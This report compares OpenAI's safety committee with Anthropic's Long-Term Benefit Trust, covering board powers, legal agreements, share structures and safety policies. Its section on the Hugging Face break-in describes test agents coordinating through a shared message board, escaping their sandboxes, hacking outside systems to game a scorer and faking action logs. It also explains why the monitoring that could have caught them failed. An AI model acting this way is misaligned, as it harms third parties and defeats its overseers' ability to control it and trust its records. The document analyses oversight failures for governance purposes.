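OpenAI's board created the safety committee on 28 May 2024, six months after Sam Altman's dismissal and return. Its first members were Altman, the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would make recommendations to the full board, so it could advise but not block anything. Its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards, so Altman, as chief executive, helped to assess procedures he was responsible for. Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, joined in June. According to OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined while Altman was still a member.

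That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee". Kolter became its chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Altman stepped down, and Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until management had dealt with safety concerns. Company leaders would brief it on the safety tests for major releases, and regular contact with the safety and security teams would give it a second source of information.

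A year later, Kolter said that OpenAI's agreements with two states largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). The agreements still mattered because they made the board answer to state officials after October 2025. Until then, it could have quietly withdrawn the powers, since it had created them.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

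In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Both agreed, on conditions, not to oppose the restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the full California terms, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a similar set.

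Under both, the committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do this even if a model meets OpenAI's own thresholds for release, so it isn't limited to checking whether managers applied the company's rules correctly.

California's agreement adds a second power that may be broader. The Foundation and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The agreement ties this right to the committee's oversight of "model development and deployment", so the right appears to cover training and testing too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, says OpenAI had not published the contract by September 2026. Outsiders therefore don't know which actions need approval, or whether the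 company may go ahead if the committee doesn't reply.

On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance the two. The stricter rule addresses the problem that a company can profit from a release whose expected harm falls mostly on outsiders, but it would be hard to prove in court what a director had considered.

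The committee's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives everything that management regularly shares with that board, and anything else the board receives about safety. This prevents managers from telling the company's directors about a danger without telling him, but they could still withhold it from both him and the directors. California's agreement doesn't explicitly give the chair the right to see raw test results, question employees or learn about an accident within a fixed time, though the unpublished documents may provide for some of this.

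The agreements restrict only the chair's other roles. He must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. California's agreement doesn't set the committee's size, prevent its other members from serving on both boards, or bar the chief executive from rejoining the committee. It also doesn't protect members from removal by the rest of the Foundation's board.

### Who can enforce the terms

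California's attorney general can take a dispute over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The agreement lists no fines. Its only parties are the attorney general and OpenAI, so an employee or member of the public who thought OpenAI had ignored the committee would have to persuade the state to act.

OpenAI also has some room to change the committee. It promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, but the same paragraph requires OpenAI only to give the attorney general advance notice of "any material changes" to the committee's authority. The paragraph sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require the attorney general's consent. California could argue that removing the power would break the promise. A smaller change, such as giving the committee a short deadline to object, would be harder to challenge.

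The attorney general may hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review matters such as a change of control or of the company's mission. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, but the agreement doesn't require the same of the Safety and Security Committee. The state officials meant to protect the safety committee's power may therefore know little about how the committee uses it.

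### From the first test to the final decision

The committee acts at the end of a procedure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Staff first test a model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks and AI research. If a model reaches the "critical" level, the framework requires OpenAI to stop developing it until suitable safeguards are in place.

The Safety Advisory Group, a staff panel, then uses the results to judge which threats matter, whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group makes recommendations to the company's leaders (OpenAI, 2025). The chief executive or someone designated in his place makes the decision, according to Stokel-Walker.

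The committee can intervene before a model is released. Kolter's testimony indicates that it holds a "final review" and can ask for more data beforehand. But by the final review, managers have chosen the safeguards and probably a launch date, so an objection disrupts the company's plans. An earlier review would make objections less disruptive, but the committee would have less evidence to judge.

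The framework is out of date. OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the text still didn't reflect the restructuring or the committee's power to halt a release that meets the thresholds. The framework also lacked specific safeguards for models at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would approve its safety framework. If that promise covers the current version, the directors share responsibility for the gaps.

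### How independent are the members?

By early September 2026, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two new directors lead banks that are OpenAI customers. Only one of the committee's four members, D'Angelo, is among the six. He runs Quora, which owns a chatbot platform that is a major OpenAI customer.

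Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board later that month, becoming its second director without a seat on the company's board. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded a nonprofit alignment research centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, but will recuse himself there from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

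Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that the Foundation have at least two such directors within a year. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. Read very literally, "current" could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, but Christiano seems to satisfy the condition's purpose.

If the other members have not changed since 2024, three of the committee's five members still sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need at least one of their votes for a majority. If the company ignored an order from the committee and the Foundation wanted to remove the company's directors, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would have to vote to do so, and at least four of those six would also sit on the company's board.

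One advantage of the overlap is that members who serve on both boards know the business and hear what management tells the company's directors. Separating the boards completely would still leave a financial interest, because the Foundation pays for its charitable work with its stake in the company, which was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. A long delay to an important model could reduce the money available for medical research.

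The committee's staffing may matter as much as its membership. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But under the agreement with California, the company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, at no charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. The directors could therefore demand their own testers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode and a critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

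### Two delays and the release of Astra

In November 2025, Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He answered under oath on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Musk's lawsuit: "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for information or more data, and that nobody had pushed back.

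Kolter's reported answers are the best public evidence that the committee has real power, but they don't identify the models, the dangers or the length of the delays. Management agreed to the committee's requests, so they tested its power less than an order management opposed would have. Managers may have agreed because they respected the committee, or because the delays were short and cost the company little.

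GPT-6 Astra was a harder case. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The company slowed Astra's development, expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating on 1 September. Given suitable tools and access, the model could find new security flaws and use them to attack many well-defended systems with little human direction.

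OpenAI later released the model anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes much stronger protections against misuse and against harmful actions by the model, along with tighter isolation and encryption during development. The committee evidently didn't block the final release and may well have approved these protections. But the release alone doesn't show whether the directors demanded any of them, or how closely the directors checked that they worked. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was devising safeguards for a critical model after building it, when the framework had called for them in advance. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework.

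### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents involved in the July break-in were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents could install software from an internal store called Artifactory, and they discovered they could leave messages for one another there.

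| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes in the software store, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | An alert led staff to the test; those on call advised that stopping it was not necessary |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the break-in, revoked the agents' access and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
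| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found exposed passwords and access keys | No recognition of the new activity |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day |

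The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. KQED reported that Hugging Face had stopped the attack by itself days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged serious mistakes. It had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the version it used in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

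### What METR found

OpenAI invited two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

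The agents wanted to pass a test that required each of them to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without doing the task, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject codes obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

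Few agents refused to take part. More than 90% of the 533 that had been active on the message board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in, although agents recognised that it went beyond their task. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records investigators examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the faked entries they found were small experiments, but the technique is worrying for oversight because directors and outside investigators rely on such records.

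The investigation had important limits. The records were so long that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, though the researchers said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

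OpenAI also chose the period the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave it as 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the records the researchers saw were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' activity in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. The report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did and why, but it can't show whether managers ignored warnings or what they told the directors.

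### When did the directors find out?

The committee knew about the break-in by 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" members on new security controls. OpenAI also placed its review of the incident under the committee's oversight and promised to discuss the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. It did not say when the briefings began, and Not For Private Gain could not determine whether the directors had heard about the earlier failures in May, June or early July.

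They probably had not heard about the message board, the most important part of the incident of 5 July. By OpenAI's account, even the leaders who handled the incident did not know about it or understand what the agents' communication meant. The warning had stopped several levels below the board of directors. Kolter's right to see what management shares with the directors would not have helped him, because the managers themselves did not have all the information.

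OpenAI responded by shutting down the tests, locking away the model responsible and pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August and, according to Not For Private Gain, restarted two days later. OpenAI's August account of these measures doesn't mention the committee, so it doesn't show whether the directors ordered the pause, approved the restart or only learned of both from management.

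### California's investigation and lawsuit

By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into the break-in, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Bonta had signed off on the restructuring a year earlier. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

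According to OpenAI's August account, the company had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The account also shows that the agents had already reached the internet in May and gained administrator access in June. OpenAI could hardly have predicted each new flaw, but after 5 July it had good reason to expect that the same kind of agent, given the same kind of task, would try again. It also had monitoring software that it could have switched on before it resumed the tests.

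In 2025, OpenAI promised that its directors would put the mission first on safety and that the committee would have power to oversee the company. It did not promise that there would be no accidents, so to show a breach, California would need evidence, for example, that the directors had put profit first or that the company had acted without an approval it needed.

### Does a power over releases cover harm before release?

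Under the text of California's agreement with OpenAI, the committee appears able to pause a test as well as stop a release. It oversees both development and deployment, and its approval right covers the company's actions in both. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that halting a release is the most the committee can demand. Even so, pausing a test is usually a milder step, so it should fall within a power that extends "up to" a halt.

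In practice, managers know they must brief the directors before a major launch, but tests don't usually go to the committee for a decision. Nobody planned to launch the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so it would never have reached a final review. On 27 June, on-call staff decided whether to continue.

Five part-time directors can't approve every experiment at a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. But they could set conditions in advance, such as requiring monitoring for every test of cyberattack skills. They could also require managers to tell the chair within a day whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to the internet. Under that rule, Kolter could have heard about the problem in late May, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff would only have needed to notice that an agent was online when it shouldn't have been, even if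 they didn't understand the message board.

Such a rule would also produce many minor reports, and directors might stop reading them carefully. The committee could require its consent only for the most serious cases, such as restarting a test after agents have taken administrator control of a company system. The directors would then have had to review the decision to resume on 7 July. They might still have approved it, since the engineers believed they had closed the gaps, but they could have asked why the monitoring was off.

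OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is the right arrangement for an emergency, because any committee would be much slower to act. In its August account, OpenAI did not give the committee a role in approving the restart.

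## Can Anthropic's trust hold the company to its mission?

OpenAI gave a safety committee the power to halt a release, but Anthropic's safeguard is less direct. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors, who oversee the chief executive. The trustees can't block a model themselves, and Anthropic's seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and win a further vote.

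The mission is part of Anthropic's legal charter. The prospectus for its share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In July 2026, a Delaware court confirmed that directors of a public benefit corporation, unlike those of an ordinary company, must not focus on shareholders' wealth alone (Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). The law therefore allows Anthropic's board to delay a profitable model for the public's sake, but it doesn't ensure that the directors will want to, so a lot depends on who picks them.

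### The original design

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Under Anthropic's published plan, five trustees with no financial interest would choose some of the company's directors in place of shareholders, and the number they chose would grow to a majority. They would elect these directors through Class T, a special class of shares that only the trust holds.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors therefore can't fill the trust with people who share their interests, but outsiders can't correct a poor choice either. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pointed out that the trust agreement might contain further rules on selection. That agreement was not public when loops wrote on 7 October, and neither was a separate voting agreement that may restrict how the trust uses its share.

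The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions, which *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described when the arrangement was new. According to loops, these actions include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to object through the directors they elected. Neither example is an ordinary release to customers, the decision Anthropic makes most often.

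### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company now has five classes of them. Three exist only to assign votes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including the election of three directors | No |
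| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic warns ordinary investors in its prospectus that they generally can't affect the outcome of any shareholder vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google, which have large commercial interests in Anthropic's growth, hold mostly non-voting shares. Investors who want faster releases can complain or sell their shares, but they can't elect a different board.

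The single Class F share belongs to the Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan. A majority of them decides how to vote the share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three of the others to agree with him, whereas Elon Musk alone controls the vote at SpaceX. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

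The founders' control could last for decades. Anthropic can issue unlimited new shares without reducing their 50.1%, and each founder can give away 98% of their own shares and still have a say. Founders can also name confidential, ranked successors (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Class F ends once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust should become more powerful as the founders leave.

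The founders can't use their general majority to remove the four directors the trust elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the prospectus, warns against adding the founders' majority and the trust's power to elect directors together as if they were shares of the same vote. Ordinarily, the board has four directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the founders.

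### Who the trustees and directors are

The trust had four members and one empty seat in late October 2026. The table takes the trustees from Lichtenberg's list, and its information on the board from loops and a Reuters report on a draft of the prospectus, which The Jerusalem Post published as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

| Person | Position | Who chose them | Background |
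|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Chair of the trust | Anthropic, as one of the first trustees | Global health; formerly at the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Trustee | The trustees | Head of a national security think tank |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee since June 2026 | The trustees | Economist; former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Trustee since October 2026 | The trustees | Harvard physicist; advises the US government on national security |
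| Dario Amodei | Director and chief executive | Founders and Class A holders | AI researcher |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board | Founders and Class A holders | Former OpenAI executive |
| Not named in the draft | Director | Founders and Class A holders | The investor Yasmin Razavi held a seat for preferred shareholders before the listing |
| Reed Hastings | Director | The trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
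| Vas Narasimhan | Director | The trust | Doctor; chief executive of the drug company Novartis |
| Chris Liddell | Director | Probably the trust | Former finance chief of Microsoft |
| Vacant in early October | Director | The trust | Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, left in May |

Liddell's entry is uncertain because Anthropic did not say who appointed him when it announced his arrival in February 2026. In April, the company announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. That requires four people, and only Hastings, Kreps and Narasimhan clearly qualified. By elimination, loops inferred that the fourth was Liddell. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, came to think it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei. If he was right, the trust's majority in April included one of the executives it was meant to help oversee. The draft prospectus lists both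 Amodeis among the directors elected by the founders and Class A holders, so Liddell probably has a trust seat now.

After Kreps resigned on 22 May, the board had six members. If the trust had not appointed Daniela Amodei, it had appointed at most three of them. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the three directors appointed by the trust had voted to delay a model and the other three to release it, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the empty seat, but they had not done so after four and a half months.

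### Do the trustees know enough about AI safety?

Two of the first trustees had worked directly on the risks of advanced AI, and both left the trust within about a year. Jason Matheny headed the research organisation RAND, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, ran his alignment research nonprofit.

Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thinks the later trustees cover foreign policy and economic disruption well, but not the danger that people lose control of AI. Stubbs can probably read a technical report more critically than most directors, although his field is astrophysics. Bernanke at least takes the danger seriously, since he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a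 good governance body but not an AI safety body.

A defender of the trust could answer that its main task is to choose directors, which requires judgment about people more than knowledge of neural networks. Bernanke has run an institution that had to resist political pressure, and Narasimhan leads a company that must prove to regulators that its products are safe. Trustees can also consult specialists, and if they were all AI researchers, many would probably have friends, former colleagues or future job prospects at Anthropic.

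This answer is sound but incomplete, because the trustees also have to notice when the directors they picked are failing. They can't do that if they can't tell a thorough test from a superficial one. None of the three directors the trust has probably chosen made a career in AI safety either. The board members who know the most about technical questions are the Amodeis, who run the company the board is supposed to supervise. Hiring two or three specialists who worked only for the trustees and outside directors would help more than replacing a trustee.

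### How the founders could remove the trust

Anthropic called the trust arrangement experimental in 2023 and allowed large supermajorities of shareholders to change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still wrote that an investor supermajority could end the trust. The charter gave investors no such power. According to loops, it allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary shares only with the consent of both the trust and a supermajority of several share classes. From this, loops concluded that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the unpublished agreement.

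The rule for dissolving the trust changed with the listing. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that dissolution now requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can override the trust | A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders | All seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders |
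| Could outside investors do it against the founders' wishes? | Possibly, if they held enough shares | No |
| Could one founder prevent it? | Not by right | Yes |

How much the second condition adds depends on whose votes count. If the Class F share counted, the founders would have 50.1% and could supply the majority themselves. Mowshowitz and Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, both say the founders need the employees' support. That suggests the employees' Class E shares count in this vote, which would make it one of the "limited matters" for which those shares exist. Popular AI says Class E votes on "specified protections", which fits this reading.

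Tallarita told NPR that if the directors disagreed over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a few months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees and neutralise their control.

Anthropic's employees might well join such an alliance. NPR put their combined shares at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people, and each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. If a long delay reduced the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million on paper and each founder more than $1 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their personal interest in the price, but a lower price would also leave less money for the causes they want to support.

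Requiring all seven founders to agree is stricter than it may look. If each independently had a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, all seven would support it only 48% of the time. But the founders aren't independent of one another. They left OpenAI together, some have known each other for more than a decade, and two are brother and sister. They would probably be unanimous more often than that, especially if they all believed that the trustees had misunderstood the evidence.

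Dissolving the trust during a dispute over safety would also harm Anthropic. The company sells mainly to businesses such as banks, insurers and drug companies, and Gadinis argues that these customers are buying trust and predictability. Regulators and the press would want to know what the trustees had objected to. The founders might therefore prefer to negotiate, and the trustees might accept less than they had wanted because they know the founders can dissolve the trust as a last resort.

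The new rule protects the trust well against investors who want higher profits, but much less well if the founders change their minds, because they know the company best and already run it.

### What a worried trustee could do

Popular AI reports that the trustees can advise the company but, under the prospectus, have no authority over its daily management or strategy. If a model due for release in two weeks seemed dangerous, a trustee would first have to learn about the problem. She could then try to persuade the directors to instruct the chief executive to wait. If they refused, a majority of trustees could replace the directors the trust had elected, and the new directors could give the instruction.

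That last step would probably take too long. When loops wrote, the trust had already spent more than four months filling one ordinary vacancy and hadn't finished. Few qualified people would agree within days to join the board of a trillion-dollar company during a fight over its most important product. The trustees could keep a list of people who had already agreed to serve, or temporarily appoint trustees to the board if the trust agreement allows it.

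The trust's power to choose directors is more useful well before a dispute than during one. Trustees can look for people who will ask for raw test results, and can decline to reappoint a director who approves everything. Directors chosen by the trust also have less reason to fear the chief executive than directors he can replace. But unlike OpenAI's committee, which was created for this purpose, Anthropic's trust has no formal right to review a release decision and block it before it takes effect. Its influence therefore depends on directors who may disagree with the trustees who elected them.

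Anthropic could close the gap without involving the trustees in routine business. For example, the board could require two directors elected by the trust to consent before the company releases a model that has crossed its most serious risk threshold. Those directors could act on a trustee's warning within a day.

### The promise to pause

What Anthropic does before a release depends on its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, linked safety tests to levels of capability, and Gadinis notes that two competitors adopted similar frameworks within months. It also included a promise for the case where Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than the company could protect them. The blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes the passage, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training."

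The post compares the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic quoted in the post says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the time, and a pause would have cost it far less than it would now.

Under the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model. They had to share their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trust before deployment. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. These rules gave the trustees information and a chance to object, but the two executives could release a model without their consent.

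In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. It separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and introduced regular risk reports, with outside review of some. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Some protections, such as securing a model against theft by a determined government, are also very hard for one company to achieve alone.

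The argument has some force. If a dangerous capability will be on the market within three months whatever Anthropic does, a pause would delay the danger by three months at most, and it would move customers, money and perhaps researchers to companies that take fewer precautions. But the argument assumes that competitors would not slow down too. If each company believes its own pause would achieve nothing, all of them will continue, even if all would prefer that everyone stopped. A credible promise by one company is one of the few things that could change what the others expect.

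Critics can also point out that Anthropic removed the promise as its models grew much more capable, which is when a commitment of this kind is supposed to start to matter. On the other hand, a promise that a company no longer intends to keep gives outsiders false confidence, and withdrawing it openly is more honest. The episode shows that the policy was always a weak constraint, because the people it bound could release themselves from it with a board vote.

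Dropping the commitment to pause is only a limited test of the trust because, by Anthropic's own count, directors appointed by the trust did not become a majority of the board until April, two months later. The present board could restore the commitment and strengthen it by requiring the trust's consent to any later change.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would remain under human control. This sounds close to the commitment that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier. Yet Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The two positions are compatible if Amodei means that he would hold back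 a model he considered unsafe, without agreeing in advance on what evidence would oblige him to. In that case, the public is again relying on his judgment, and on the willingness of seven directors to question it.

### Did the trust influence the release of Mythos?

The best evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety is its decision in spring 2026 to give only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. In their prospectus letter, the founders write that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Gadinis considers the decision a good example of a company applying its principles openly to a difficult case.

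The decision is much weaker evidence about the trust. Gadinis doesn't mention the trustees in connection with it, and the founders wrote their letter to persuade investors. Amodei had warned about such dangers for years and may have wanted a limited release anyway. To show that the trust made a difference, its supporters would need a case in which the trustees or their directors caused management to change its plans. An account from unnamed insiders would be a start, but they may want to make the trust or the company look good. A dated record of what management had planned and what the trustees then asked for would be far more convincing.

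The trust could supply such evidence itself. loops notes that the trust doesn't have to make any public filings, but the trustees could publish a page each year on how often they met, whether they saw each risk report before release, and how many times they asked for a delay. At OpenAI, the public learned that the safety committee had twice asked for a delay only because the committee's chair had to testify in a lawsuit.

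### When a guardian harms the mission

Jesse Fried, a corporate law professor at Harvard, objects to the trust for nearly the opposite reason to Tallarita. He worries that people appointed to guard a mission may have too much power and too little to lose. His example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let an independent board protect the brand's social mission.

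In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Seven US states responded by selling a total of almost $1 billion of pension fund investments in Unilever. Fried told Fortune that "basically these people could do whatever they wanted," however much it damaged Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. He called the arrangement ill-considered and had assumed nobody would copy it.

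Fortune describes the OpenAI nonprofit board's control of a commercial subsidiary as the same structure in a different industry. The board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 hurt OpenAI's mission as well as its owners. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left the board, and prominent safety researchers later left the company. The board might have kept more influence over OpenAI's models if it had not tried to dismiss Altman.

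Anthropic's trustees could make a similar mistake. If they forced out Amodei over a danger his staff considered minor, hundreds of researchers might move to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The trustees would have lost no money and might still believe they had done their duty.

The comparison with ice cream has limits. The harm Fried describes fell on Unilever and its shareholders, and protecting shareholders is a sensible aim when the worst result of a bad decision is a boycott. But Anthropic's trustees were given power because a dangerous model could harm millions of people who own no shares. Some decisions that are right for those people will cost investors money. Anthropic disclosed this to buyers in its prospectus, according to The Jerusalem Post.

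Anthropic's trustees also have less freedom than Ben & Jerry's board did. They act through directors who must consider shareholders' interests along with everyone else's, and the founders can dissolve the trust with enough support. The founders' power to override the trust, which alarms Tallarita, therefore partly answers Fried. If that power were harder to use, determined trustees could better protect the public against the founders, but foolish trustees could also do more damage. Anthropic has chosen to trust its founders more than its trustees. That choice may be right while the founders are unusually worried about AI, but it gets riskier if wealth or competition changes their views.

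### The break with the safety movement

Many people who once saw Anthropic as the most responsible developer no longer do. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches and campaigns on AI risks, called the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By 24 November, the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the organisers' newsletter, *AISN #86*.

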